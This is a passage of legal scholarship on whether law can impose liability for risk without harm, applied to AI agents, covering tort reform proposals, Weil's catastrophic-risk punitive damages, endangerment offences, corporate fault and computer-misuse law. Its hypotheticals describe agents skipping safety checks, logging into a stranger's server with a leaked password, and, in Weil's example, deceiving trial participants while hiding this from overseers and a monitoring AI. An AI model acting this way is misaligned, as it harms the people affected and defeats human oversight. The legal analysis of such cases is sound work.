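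The server's owner has no claim under the directive because the agent destroyed nothing, pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself, and only natural persons can claim. The directive does not affect claims under contract, national fault-based law or the EU's data protection regulation. That regulation allows compensation for non-material damage such as distress, which might help people whose personal files an agent had read. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the regulation without actual damage does not give a right to compensation.

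The directive mainly makes the manufacturer liable, which for software includes the developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an importer can be liable too. A deployer that only uses another company's agent is not usually liable under the directive, however badly it supervises the agent. It can become liable as a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own name, or substantially modifies it and then puts it into service. A laboratory that builds an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. It could be liable under the directive if the agent wiped a stranger's personal files during a test, but not if the agent harmed nobody.

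### Goldberg and Zipursky's defence of the rule

The courts in *Buckley* and *Lowe* relied mainly on precedent and practical worries. In *Unrealized Torts*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) argue from principle that the duty in negligence is a duty to take care not to injure others, not a duty to avoid creating risks. On this view, the storage company was careless but did not violate its duty to the customer whose files were intact, because it did not injure that customer. In their account, tort law exists to let people who have been wronged seek redress from whoever wronged them, which they call "civil recourse", and without an injury nobody has been wronged. Criminal law can punish an attempt, but they maintain that tort law has no equivalent.

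They concede that this is hard to explain if the purpose of tort law is to deter carelessness, since a careless act is equally worth deterring whether or not it causes harm. But their account fits the decisions, and it explains how Metro-North could admit negligence and still owe Buckley nothing.

The account also explains why courts that allow monitoring claims are often reluctant to award a lump sum. Goldberg and Zipursky see such a claim as a request for help before an injury develops, and think a court should respond by ordering the defendant to fund the tests. The New Jersey and Utah courts similarly recommended court-supervised funds. Such an order might have helped the server's owner if it had gone to court before hiring the investigators. Once it had paid them, its claim looked like an ordinary one for damages, but nobody would advise waiting for a judge while an intruder might still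 be in the system.

Adar and Perry, who want to abolish the harm requirement, dispute this account of the duty. They argue that negligence law requires people to keep foreseeable risks to a reasonable level, and has never required them to avoid all injury to others. On their view, the storage company breaches its duty to the customer as soon as it exposes the customer's files to an unreasonable risk. Their argument is strong on breach, because a court judges carelessness by what the company could have known at the time, not by how things turned out. It is a weaker reason to let the customer sue, because a duty can exist to protect someone from injury without entitling them to money when they are not injured.

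Even if Goldberg and Zipursky are right, their argument covers only what one private party can demand from another. A regulator can fine the storage company for skipped checks without showing that the company wronged the regulator, so the company could not use their argument as a defence to the fine.

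## Proposals to make risk itself a ground for damages

Adar and Perry would let people sue in negligence as soon as someone exposes them to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. The storage company's customer, who has no claim under current private law, could then sue over a skipped backup check even though every file survived. The customer still could not get compensation because they lost nothing, but a court could grant other remedies.

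### Adar and Perry's three arguments

Adar and Perry argue that the present rules contradict each other. A breach of duty comes before any harm it causes, so the company must already have done something legally wrong when its agent skipped the check. Yet a court would treat the customer as if no wrong had occurred. They ask what makes the resulting harm wrongful if carelessness is not wrongful in itself.

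Courts could also remove the contradiction by dropping the duty of care. People could then take unreasonable risks as long as they paid for any accidents. Adar and Perry reject that option, and point out that other wrongs, such as libel, already require no proof of damage. But there is no contradiction if the duty is only a duty not to injure, as Goldberg and Zipursky hold.

The fairness argument for these proposals is that, by going without a lock on deletions, the company takes more freedom than the law allows and leaves the customer with less security than the customer is legally entitled to, whether or not any files are lost. Risk also has side effects, such as fear, spending on precautions and higher insurance premiums. The server's owner, for example, paid $40,000 to investigate a strange login.

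The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib defends the harm requirement by arguing that injury singles out one claimant from everyone else who was at risk. Adar and Perry answer that the duty of care already does this. Their answer is convincing for the customer, whose files the company agreed to look after, but less convincing for the server's owner, because thousands of other owners were in much the same position until the agent found the password.

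Goldberg and Zipursky also worry about freedom, since people might find life intolerable if they could be sued for every careless moment. Adar and Perry reply that the law already allows reasonable risks and that nobody needs the freedom to take unreasonable ones. The worry seems more serious for a driver who looks away for a second than for a company with a year of logged violations.

The efficiency argument uses a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is worth taking if its cost (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). For the storage company, PL is $2,000 per skip, or $200,000 a year. If a lock costs $50,000 a year (another invented figure) and prevents every skip, the company should buy it.

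Adar and Perry argue that companies misjudge risks, rely on insurance or lack the money to pay, so the threat of paying for actual losses may not make them take precautions, as it would in theory. Once a court can see that a cheap precaution is missing, they think it has no reason to wait for an accident.

### Five remedies

Adar and Perry call an **injunction** the most powerful remedy in tort. A court would order the company to install the lock. One customer's suit would protect all the others, and the company would pay only for the lock and the lawsuit. Existing law lets courts forbid some threatened wrongs only when harm is highly probable. The storage company has about an 18% chance of at least one loss in a year, which is probably too low to qualify. Under the reform, the customer could instead rely on a continuing unreasonable risk, but the court would still weigh both sides' interests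 and ask whether damages would be an adequate remedy. Adar and Perry expect damages to be inadequate mostly when the risk is of serious personal injury, so a court might still refuse an order to a customer worried about files. An injunction also cannot remedy a risk that has already passed.

**Nominal damages** are a token sum awarded to acknowledge a violation of the claimant's rights. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the US Supreme Court accepted them as a remedy for a past violation of a constitutional right. Few customers would pay a lawyer to win perhaps a dollar and a finding that the company had done wrong.

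Punitive damages require outrageous conduct, usually malice or reckless indifference to others' rights. A single skipped check would not qualify, but a manager who saw 100 skipped checks in the log and refused to pay for a lock to prevent more might be reckless. Texas courts have required actual damage before awarding punitive damages, while Wisconsin's supreme court has allowed them on top of nominal damages.

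**Disgorgement** takes away what the defendant gained by the wrong, in this case the $50,000 it saved by not buying the lock. Adar and Perry think this is fairest when a defendant knowingly skipped a precaution to save money. But the company made one saving at the expense of many customers. Paying it all to the first customer who sues would be a windfall, and paying it to each of them would take the same money many times over. Disgorgement is also a weak deterrent if violations often go undiscovered, because a company that is caught loses only what it saved.

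**Risk-based damages** would equal the expected harm, which is $2,000 per skip. Courts do not award them now. Adar and Perry advise caution and would usually prefer an injunction, or punitive damages for a few selected claimants.

The reform might help the server's owner more than the customer. Adar and Perry expect that people who knew they had a claim could recover the cost of reasonable steps to prevent an injury, and the $40,000 investigation looks like such a step. In return, people who failed to take reasonable steps could lose damages for any harm those steps would have prevented.

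### Sharing out $2,000

Suppose a court awarded $2,000 in risk-based damages against the storage company for one deletion job. A customer who owned all the files in the job would receive the full amount, but 500 customers with equal shares would receive $4 each. Customers would not normally know about the skipped check, since the log belongs to the company, and nobody would sue alone for $4.

With a 0.2% chance of loss, there would be 500 potential claims over skipped checks for every actual loss, even with one customer per job. Adar and Perry reply that most people never learn of a risk they have escaped, and that those who do seldom sue. Where many people face the same risk, courts can combine their claims in a class action. These points address the fear of too many lawsuits, but if so few people sue, the company would rarely pay for its skipped checks unless lawyers found out about them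 and organised a class.

The claimants would also have to prove the 0.2%, because the log records how many checks the agent skipped but not how likely each skip was to destroy data. A court knows the size of the loss after an accident, but Adar and Perry concede that before one it has to estimate both the probability and the loss, which makes the case more expensive.

The company might also pay twice, once for the risk and again for the loss. The table shows the company's expected cost under different rules, assuming that everyone entitled to money claims it.

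| Rule | Expected cost per skip | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for actual losses only | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Risk-based damages, plus full damages for any loss | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| The same, but the court subtracts the risk-based payment from damages for a loss | $3,996 | $399,600 |
| Risk-based payments into a fund that compensates victims, with no suits for losses | $2,000 | $200,000 |

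The second rule costs the company 2PL and the third costs it PL(2 − P). Subtracting the earlier payment saves the company little, because 99.8% of skips cause no loss and so lead to no later payment that could be reduced.

Scheuerman (2012), who opposes liability for risk alone, quotes a calculation by Judge Frank Easterbrook. A manufacturer sells 1,000 widgets, of which ten fail and cause $50,000 of damage each, so it owes $500,000. If the other 990 buyers can each claim $500 for the risk, it owes another $495,000. Easterbrook thought the manufacturer would then spend too much on safety.

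Adar and Perry reply that the objection applies to strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays even if it was careful. In negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so higher damages give it no reason to do more. That is correct if courts judge care accurately, but suppose a court wrongly decided that the storage company should have had people recheck all 10,000 jobs. At $30 each, the rechecks would cost $300,000 a year and prevent $200,000 of expected losses. The company would skip them if its expected liability was $200,000, but would do them if it was $399,600.

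Adar and Perry suggest letting each person sue only once, either for the risk or for the loss. Ronen Avraham, who reviewed their article for the online law journal Jotwell, notes that some claimants would regret their choice. A customer who accepted $2,000 for the risk and later lost data worth $1 million would have recovered 0.2% of the loss.

The rule also works only while the outcome is unknown. People exposed to asbestos may wait decades to learn whether they will fall ill, but after a deletion someone can usually find out the same day whether a backup exists. Customers with intact files would then claim $2,000 and those with lost files would claim $1 million, so the company's expected cost would still be $3,996 per skip.

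The law professor Christopher Schroeder proposed the fund in the last row of the table. The storage company would pay in $200,000 a year and cause one $1 million loss every five years on average, so the fund would break even before running costs. Adar and Perry object that the fund would be very expensive to run and would resemble a system of administrative fines more than tort law. That resemblance may be a reason to have a regulator collect the money from AI deployers instead.

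### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Risk-based damages would be easier to justify if being put at risk were itself a loss to the customer. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that it is. She describes an airline that neglects its planes. One of a plane's two engines fails in mid-flight, the plane lands safely, and the passengers hear about the failure only afterwards. Finkelstein thinks they were still worse off than passengers on a sound plane. She also compares risk to a lottery ticket. If a friend buys you one, you have reason to be grateful even if it does not win, which suggests that a chance of gain is a benefit and that a chance of loss is likewise a harm.

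Scheuerman replies that the passengers' health is unchanged. They may be distressed when they learn about the engine, but some may feel relief or even joy. The lottery example is also weaker than it seems, because the recipient may be grateful for the friend's kindness rather than for the losing ticket.

The philosopher Stephen Perry, whose argument Scheuerman adopts, says that a risk usually describes only what people do not know. Someone with complete knowledge of the causes could say whether the defendant had injured the claimant, and no separate loss would remain. Perry makes a possible exception for truly random processes, such as the decay of an atom. The storage company's case fits Perry's main argument well, because a backup either existed or did not when the agent deleted the files, and the 0.2% described only someone's uncertainty about which was true.

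The figure also depends on which group of deletion jobs a court looks at. Suppose 90% of jobs involve files with an automatic nightly copy, so a skipped check does no damage, and the other 10% carry a 2% chance of loss. The average chance of loss is still 0.2%. Any customer could claim $2,000 if the court looked at all jobs, but if it looked only at similar jobs, a customer with nightly copies could claim nothing and one without them could claim $20,000. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) concludes that imposing a risk in this statistical sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if harm is a precondition for both.

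John Oberdiek, another philosopher, argues that risk harms people by taking away some of their options. Adar and Perry give the example of people who refuse to wear masks on a plane during a pandemic, which makes it harder for others to fly. Similarly, a customer of the storage company can't safely leave its only copy there while the risk lasts, and that is a real loss. It is harder to see what a customer lost through a single skip last March that did no damage, and the lost option gives no reason to value the loss at $2,000.

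Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, distinguishes whether imposing a risk wrongs someone from whether it harms them. A drunk driver who narrowly misses an unaware pedestrian has wronged him on several plausible accounts, but whether she has also harmed him is a further question. Adar and Perry need only the claim that imposing the risk is a wrong, and they doubt that risk is harm. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, also defend liability for imposing risks, and according to Scheuerman they accept that a risk is not a harm. Bnefsi (2023) proposes a new tort for such cases, "infliction of precarity".

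Perry's argument therefore weakens the case for paying claimants $2,000, but it does not defeat the proposal to let them sue. Adar and Perry justify risk-based damages mainly as a deterrent. Damages deter equally well whoever receives them, so deterrence is no particular reason to pay the customer.

### Scheuerman's objections and the cases against her

A few American courts have already allowed similar claims. In *Microsoft v. Manning* (1995), buyers complained that a file-compression feature could destroy their data, and asked for the cost of an upgrade. Microsoft replied that only 0.3% of users had lost anything. A Texas appeals court let the class action continue, reasoning that software has no fixed lifespan, so the defect could still appear later.

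In *Lloyd v. General Motors* (2007), Maryland's highest court allowed car owners to seek the cost of replacing seats that could collapse in a crash, though none of them had been hurt. It held that a more serious possible injury could support a claim at a lower probability. But the ruling covers only risks of death or personal injury, so it would not help someone whose files were in danger.

Scheuerman reports that most courts have rejected such suits. Even these two cases offer limited support for risk-based damages, because the claimants wanted money to remove a continuing danger, not compensation for a past one. A customer might cite *Manning* to demand a lock, but could hardly use it to claim $2,000 for a skip that is over.

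Scheuerman thinks liability for actual injuries already gives companies enough reason to be careful. She also argues that payments for risk go to the wrong people. If a car defect has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 million accident, a million owners receive $10 each, and nearly all of them are better off. Like the Supreme Court in *Buckley*, she worries that such payments could leave too little for people injured later. She adds that this possibility gives everyone a reason to claim early.

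Buyers may also end up funding their own damages, because a manufacturer that expects to pay every buyer for the risk will raise its price. They would also lose part of the money to lawyers. This objection applies well to the storage company's customers, who pay its fees, but not to the server's owner, who never bought anything from the company.

Scheuerman limits her conclusion to "private" risks, such as those from an ordinary car, which are local and largely within people's own control. She leaves open whether courts should award damages for "public" risks, which are widespread and outside the individual's understanding and control. A customer who knows about the skipped checks can keep another copy, so that risk is fairly private. The risk from an agent that may attack any server on the internet looks more public. She would send people whose claims she rejects to administrative agencies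 instead of the courts.

### Weil's punitive damages for catastrophic risk

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, courts award punitive damages for the risk that it could have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. A company that caused $1 trillion of damage would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no working courts. The threat of having to pay compensation afterward therefore gives the company too little reason to prevent such an event.

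He imagines an AI agent that runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill. The agent has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and in another job the results could have been far worse.

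The calculation has three steps:

- Each participant suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to 100 × $100,000 = $10 million.
- The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.
- Divided among 100 participants, that is $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000.

Weil calls such an accident a "near miss" because it could have been much worse, but it still injured 100 people. If a nurse had discovered the deception before anyone took the drug, the incident would have revealed the same 0.2% risk, but the company would not owe the $2 billion because nobody would have an injury to sue over. Nobody would have one in AISI's incident either, in which the maintainer rejected the malicious code. Under Weil's proposal, a company would pay for the greater harm it risked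 only if it had caused a smaller one. To cover a violation that harmed nobody, a court would also have to adopt something like Adar and Perry's reform and add punitive damages to a nominal award.

The proposal also depends on small accidents being fairly common. If a system with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe had only a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first, the company would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk. A court could multiply the award by ten, but few companies could pay $20 billion. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his method would fail for catastrophes that give no warning, but he sees no strong reason to expect that warnings will be rare.

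He also suggests compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company would then pay for risk from the time it deployed the system, before any accident. This part of his plan could reach harmless violations, because an insurer that saw 100 skipped checks in a log could raise the premium.

Critics can fairly object that the 0.2% is a guess. If the true figure were 0.02%, the right award would be $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some such estimate, even if nobody states it, and that a jury has better evidence than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. That is true, but the jury also knows that 100 people got sick, and Adar and Perry cite research on hindsight bias, which leads people to exaggerate how likely an accident was once they know it happened.

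A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. The clinical trial's operator, for example, could phone each participant to confirm consent, which would stop this kind of lawsuit but leave the agent just as willing to deceive people elsewhere. Weil admits this is possible but doubts that it is likely. He has also proposed tying punitive damages to how much the cheapest precautions against the small harm would reduce the catastrophic risk. The operator would then owe more for neglecting a precaution that made the agent more honest in general than for neglecting the phone call. This approach is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate that reduction in risk as well.

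Existing limits on punitive damages are a more immediate obstacle. Claimants usually have to prove malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be impossible in most AI cases. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages are more likely to be constitutional if they are less than ten times the compensation. In Weil's example, they are $2 billion, or 200 times the compensation. At nine times, they would be $90 million, or 4.5% of that amount.

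Weil replies that some precedents support higher multiples, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement. But they could not override a constitutional limit. The best argument for his figure may be that the Supreme Court has compared punitive damages with "harm or potential harm", a point Adar and Perry mention. A $2 billion award is small relative to $1 trillion in potential harm. A court might still object that most of this potential harm threatened people other than the 100 claimants.

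Even with all these changes, the proposal would have little effect on a public body such as AISI. Weil notes that the law shields many governments from liability, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages.

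## Crimes of endangerment and whether they reach a deployer

A prosecutor acts for the public, so a criminal case does not need a claimant who has lost something. Some crimes, including attempts to cause harm, are complete before anyone gets hurt. A person commits an endangerment offence by creating a risk of harm, whether or not the harm follows and usually without wanting it to.

Most endangerment offences protect people from physical harm, so the storage company's deleted files are a poor test of them. Suppose instead that a hospital's agent must check each patient's allergy record before releasing a medicine order. It skips the check on 200 orders a year, but no patient has been harmed so far. One order in 200 conflicts with the patient's allergies, and each conflicting order has a 10% chance of killing or seriously injuring the patient, after accounting for the chance that a nurse catches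 the error in time. These figures are invented.

### Attempts need intent

Many American states base their criminal law partly on the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under section 5.01 of the Code, a person is guilty of attempting a crime defined by its result, such as a killing, only if they act with the purpose of causing that result or believe that it will follow. Nobody at the hospital wants to poison a patient or believes that it will happen.

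Cahill's *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law* quotes the legal scholar Donald Stuart on a pharmacist who makes up a prescription with gross carelessness. If the patient dies, the pharmacist is guilty of manslaughter. Stuart saw every reason to convict the pharmacist of attempted manslaughter if someone discovers the error by chance before it does any damage. The hospital's case is much the same, but almost every American court to consider such a crime has rejected it, with Colorado the exception. Cahill thinks the courts' position is weaker than it looks, because the wording of at least 16 states' attempt laws does not clearly rule the crime out.

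If a company orders an agent to break into a rival's network and a firewall stops it, the people who gave the order can be guilty of an attempt. AISI's incident was different because nobody at AISI wanted the agents to attack a real software project. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that an AI agent cannot have a guilty mind in law, so the agents' persistence does not supply the missing intent.

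In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, Duff gives a reason to treat attacks and endangerment as separate kinds of crime. An attack fails if its victim escapes unhurt, but someone who endangers another person without harming them has not failed at anything and may even be relieved. Duff thinks an attack shows hostility to its victim, while culpable endangerment typically shows indifference. A hospital that leaves a faulty agent running could be guilty of indifference, but hardly of hostility.

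### Reckless endangerment and dangerous driving

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code creates a general offence of reckless endangerment. A prosecutor has to prove three things:

- The defendant engaged in some conduct. The section does not limit it to particular activities or tools.
- The conduct placed another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury, or may have done so.
- The defendant was reckless, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Ignoring the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would have behaved.

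The prosecutor does not have to prove an injury. The offence is only a misdemeanour, a less serious crime.

Cahill counted 24 states with a general offence of this kind in 2007, but their wording varied. Ten required a substantial risk of serious injury, while two covered any risk of serious injury. Another five required a substantial risk of any injury, and two covered any risk of any injury. The other five followed the Code and covered conduct that "may place" someone in danger. The same skipped allergy check could therefore be a crime in some states but not others.

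English law has no general offence of endangerment, but it has many specific ones. The best known is dangerous driving, under section 2 of the Road Traffic Act 1988. The driving must fall far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and its danger must be obvious to such a driver. The offence is wider than section 211.2 because the defendant need not have noticed the danger, and because the danger can be of serious damage to property rather than of injury, but it covers only driving.

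A comparable offence for agents would be much easier to prove than recklessness, because a court would compare the hospital with a competent deployer without having to find out what anyone was thinking. But while courts have a century of experience with competent drivers, they have very little with competent deployers, whose standard practice may change in a few months.

Dangerous driving is unusual in covering danger to property. Duff notes that neither English nor American law has a general offence of endangering property, although some offences cover particular methods, such as starting a fire or causing an explosion. The storage company can therefore expose its customers to an expected loss of $200,000 a year without committing an endangerment offence, even if its managers know about the risk. Deploying an agent that puts customers' money at risk is generally not an endangerment offence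 either.

### Concrete and abstract danger

Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, describe a driver who takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If another car is coming and the two just miss each other, the driver has put a particular person in danger, which German lawyers call concrete endangerment. If the road is empty, the driver has put nobody in danger but has still taken the risk of doing so. This is a form of abstract endangerment, in which the law bans a type of act because it is usually dangerous.

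Under German law, driving while unfit through drink carries up to one year in prison, or up to five years if this endangers someone's life or limb, or valuable property. English law and section 211.2 can cover the driver in both cases.

In the hospital, on average one skipped check in 200 involves a patient with a relevant allergy, and only that patient is in concrete danger. In about 37% of years (0.995^200), no skipped check involves such a patient, and all the danger is abstract. A prosecutor in a state with the "may place" wording would not have to find an allergic patient. In a state that requires the creation of a substantial risk, the hospital could argue that it created none, at least in the years without such a patient.

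Drink-driving limits are abstract in a further way. Suppose a woman knows from tests that she can drive safely with slightly more alcohol in her blood than the limit allows. If she does so, she commits the English offence of driving over the limit, but Duff and Marshall say she neither creates nor takes an unreasonable risk. They think it misleading to call her conduct endangerment of any kind.

Duff and Marshall distinguish two reasons for making something a crime. The first is that the conduct is itself wrongfully harmful or dangerous, which doesn't apply to this driver. The second is that making it a crime would prevent harm, even if some of the people the law catches are harmless. They think the second reason more plausibly justifies a fixed limit, though they accept that such rules can easily be too broad.

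A legislature could make it a crime to run a medicine agent without an automatic lock that blocks each order until the agent has checked for allergies. The law would be clear and easy to enforce, but it would also cover a hospital where a pharmacist checks every order by hand, which may be just as safe. *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the Criminal Law* (Fissell, 2014) gives the more extreme example of laws against underage possession of alcohol. Some young people are mature and some of the alcohol is never drunk, so many violations create no risk.

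Duff and Marshall point out that a vague rule also has problems. If the law said only that people must take reasonable care not to make it too easy for others to do harm, nobody would know how to store a gun. A deployer told only to keep its agents "reasonably safe" would face similar uncertainty. One partial remedy is section 2.12 of the Model Penal Code, which requires courts to dismiss a prosecution if the conduct did not cause or threaten the harm that the law was meant to prevent. It could protect the hospital with the careful pharmacist, or a deployer whose agent broke a trivial rule about message format.

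### If the outcome was already settled

By the time of a trial, anyone can look up which patients had an allergy. Skipping the allergy check could not have affected the others. Whether an allergic patient received the drug and reacted to it is also settled by then. It is therefore hard to say in what sense any of the patients was at risk.

Most endangerment offences, including most of those based on section 211.2, treat a risk as a fact about the world that exists whatever the defendant believed. Westen (2011), in *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law*, argues that this is a problem because lawyers usually understand risk as a probability, and if the harm does not happen, no such fact seems to remain. Stephen Perry's argument that a risk describes only what people do not know raises much the same difficulty for damages.

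Westen would replace probability with a counterfactual judgment, one about what would have happened if the facts had been different. Courts already make similar judgments about attempts that could not have succeeded, such as a thief's attempt to steal from an empty pocket. In the hospital, a court might ask whether the allergic patient would have died if the nurse who spotted the error had been on a break. That is easier to imagine than an allergy in a patient who has none, but a court willing to imagine such allergies would find 200 dangerous acts instead of one. Somebody has to decide how far the court may depart from the actual facts, and that decision could determine the outcome.

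A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand. On that approach, each skipped check carried a 0.5% chance of a conflict, and a conflict carried a 10% chance of serious harm, so the overall chance of serious harm was 1 in 2,000. This approach is more practical and suits a deployer with good logs, but it makes the danger depend partly on the evidence available to the hospital, not only on the facts about the patient.

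### Husak's limits

Endangerment offences can expand almost without limit, because nearly any conduct increases the chance of some harm. Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, proposes five restrictions on crimes that do not require harm. He derives them from attempts and similar crimes, and extends them more tentatively to simple bans, such as those on possessing something.

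The first is that the harm risked must be one that it would be a crime to cause on purpose, such as poisoning a patient or wiping a stranger's files. Annoying a customer with a badly written email is not a crime even when done on purpose, so no legislature should make it a crime to run an agent that might do it.

Husak also requires a high degree of fault. Selling a gun makes a shooting more likely, but that alone does not justify punishing the seller. The case for punishment is clearest when the seller wants the crime to happen. Husak reports disagreement about whether knowledge or recklessness is enough. The answer matters for deployers because they almost never want their agents to hurt anyone.

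The conduct must actually increase the risk of harm and be close enough to that harm. A hospital could use its logs to show whether orders released without a check led to more conflicts. Buying the agent is too remote from an injury to count as a crime, but connecting it to live medicine orders without a lock is much closer.

His last restriction, which he holds least firmly, would spare people who voluntarily stop before causing harm. A hospital that found the skipped checks and stopped the agent on its own initiative would have a good claim to this protection, but one that stopped it only when an inspector arrived would not. Existing law is inconsistent on this point, since people who abandon an attempt often have a defence, but a burglar who enters a house to steal and then changes his mind does not.

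### What people at the hospital knew

Since the agent cannot have a guilty mind, a prosecutor has to show that a person was reckless. *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction* (Greenberg, 2023) describes the usual rule in England and America, under which a reckless person is aware of the risk, while a negligent person is not but should have been. If a statute does not mention fault, courts in both countries normally presume that the crime requires at least recklessness.

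Suppose three hospitals have agents that skip the same 200 checks. The first hospital tested its agent properly and had no warning of the skipping, which began after an update. Nobody there was reckless. If the staff should have noticed but did not, they were negligent, which is not enough under section 211.2. The hospital would be at greater risk of criminal liability in Florida and Montana, which have offences of negligent endangerment.

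The common knowledge that agents sometimes break rules is too general for a prosecutor to rely on. Duff and Marshall make the same point about driving. Driving always creates some risk, so to accuse someone of driving dangerously, you have to show more than that they drove.

At the second hospital, the pharmacy manager read three alerts about skipped checks and left the agent running. This looks like conscious disregard of a risk, but the prosecutor must also show that the risk was substantial. A single order carried only a 1 in 2,000 chance of death or serious injury, but over a year of 200 skipped checks, the chance of at least one was about 9.5%. The prosecutor should therefore charge the manager's decision to keep using the agent, not the agent's individual acts. Neither the Code nor the courts set a percentage at which a risk becomes substantial, so the 9.5% figure would help the prosecutor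 but not guarantee a conviction.

The manager could also argue that doing nothing is not a crime. Krook notes that common law courts are reluctant to punish omissions, and that the main exception is for people who had the power to control someone else's actions, such as a passenger who could have prevented dangerous driving. He thinks a developer is too far from the user's task to resemble that passenger. A deployer is much closer, because the manager could have switched the agent off. A hospital also has a duty to look after its patients, which makes a failure to act harder to excuse.

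It matters whether the manager opened the alerts. Greenberg explains that awareness here is a lasting state, like knowledge, so a manager who read the alerts on Monday is still aware of them on Thursday, even while thinking about something else. A manager who never opened them was not aware. Duff has suggested instead that failing to notice an obvious risk can itself be reckless if it shows how little the person cared about the potential victims. Greenberg replies that nobody can accept a risk without knowing about it. That seems right as an account of acceptance, but it means a manager can gain some protection by leaving the alerts unread. Courts limit this protection by treating people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it.

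At the third hospital, the operations director switched off the lock because it added a minute to each order. This is the strongest case for liability because switching off a safeguard is an act, so the argument about omissions does not apply, and anyone who knows what the lock is for knows what may happen without it. But the risk must still be unjustifiable. If the lock had been blocking urgent medicines by mistake, switching it off for an hour might have been the safer choice. AISI likewise had a reason to switch off the developers' filters, but not to leave the runs unwatched.

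Even a prosecutor with a strong case would have to decide how many crimes to charge. Cahill found that American courts disagree about whether one act that endangers several people is one offence or several. The third hospital's director made one decision but could face a single charge, one for each allergic patient, or 200 charges.

### How a company is credited with what its people know

The manager and the director are individuals, but the deployer is usually a company. English law has traditionally treated a company as having a guilty mind only if someone who represented its "controlling mind and will" had one. Krook says that in practice this means a few directors and senior managers. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket's manager was too junior for his fault to count as the company's. The pharmacy manager who ignored the alerts might well be too junior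 as well.

The rule is harder on small companies than on large ones. In a firm of five people, the person who reads the alerts may be a director, while in a hospital group with 20,000 staff the alerts may never reach a director. Parliament widened the rule in 2023 for economic crimes such as fraud, so that a company is guilty if a senior manager commits one while acting within their authority. A government bill introduced in 2025 extends this to all crimes.

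American federal courts go much further. Since a Supreme Court decision of 1909, a company can be guilty because of what any employee did at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. But reckless endangerment is mostly a matter for the states, and for most ordinary crimes the Model Penal Code requires that the board or a senior manager authorised the offence, took part in it or recklessly tolerated it. A senior manager who saw the alerts and did nothing would meet the last of these conditions.

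Neither approach deals well with knowledge that is split between several people. An engineer may know that the lock is off, and a nurse may know that the agent skips checks, but nobody knows both. In a 1987 case about a bank's failure to report cash withdrawals, an American appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. English courts have refused to do this.

Krook prefers the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", under which a company's policies and working practices can show its state of mind. The High Court of Australia discussed it in *Productivity Partners* (2024), a civil case about how a college enrolled its students. Krook suggests that a technology company with poor safety standards and no proper testing could count as reckless on this basis, though the law would have to change first. The idea fits the third hospital, where running without a lock became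 normal practice. It fits the first hospital less well, because the system there was sound until an update broke it.

### Failure to prevent

British legislators have also created offences that do not require proof of what senior people knew. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to benefit it, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Since September 2025, large organisations have faced a similar offence for fraud, with a defence of reasonable procedures. Fraud can be complete as soon as someone makes a dishonest statement for gain, even if nobody believes it, so the offence does not require harm.

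These offences still do not cover an agent that acts on its own. The prosecutor has to show that a person committed the bribery or fraud, and in law an AI agent is not a person and cannot be dishonest. A company may be guilty if an employee uses an agent to defraud customers, but if the agent makes a false statement on its own to close a sale, there is no underlying fraud for the company to have failed to prevent.

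A legislature could fill this gap by making a deployer guilty if its agent did something that would be a crime for a person who knew the facts, unless the deployer had reasonable procedures. The first hospital would probably be acquitted, since it tested its agent and had no warning. The other two would find it very hard to show that their procedures were reasonable. The offence would also give companies a reason to keep records of their testing, because they would have to prove the defence. Its main weakness is that there is no agreed standard yet for reasonable procedures for agents.

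### Entering a computer without permission

Computer crimes come closest to the violations that agents have committed, and the basic offences do not require damage. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, for which reading a file is generally enough.

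The storage company's agent logged in to a stranger's server with a leaked password. An employee who did this deliberately would have committed a crime in both countries, even though nothing on the server changed. But nobody at the company knew about the login, so nobody there had the knowledge or intent that the offences require. Proving that the company was reckless in giving its agent so much freedom would not help the prosecutor, because recklessness about access is not enough for either offence.

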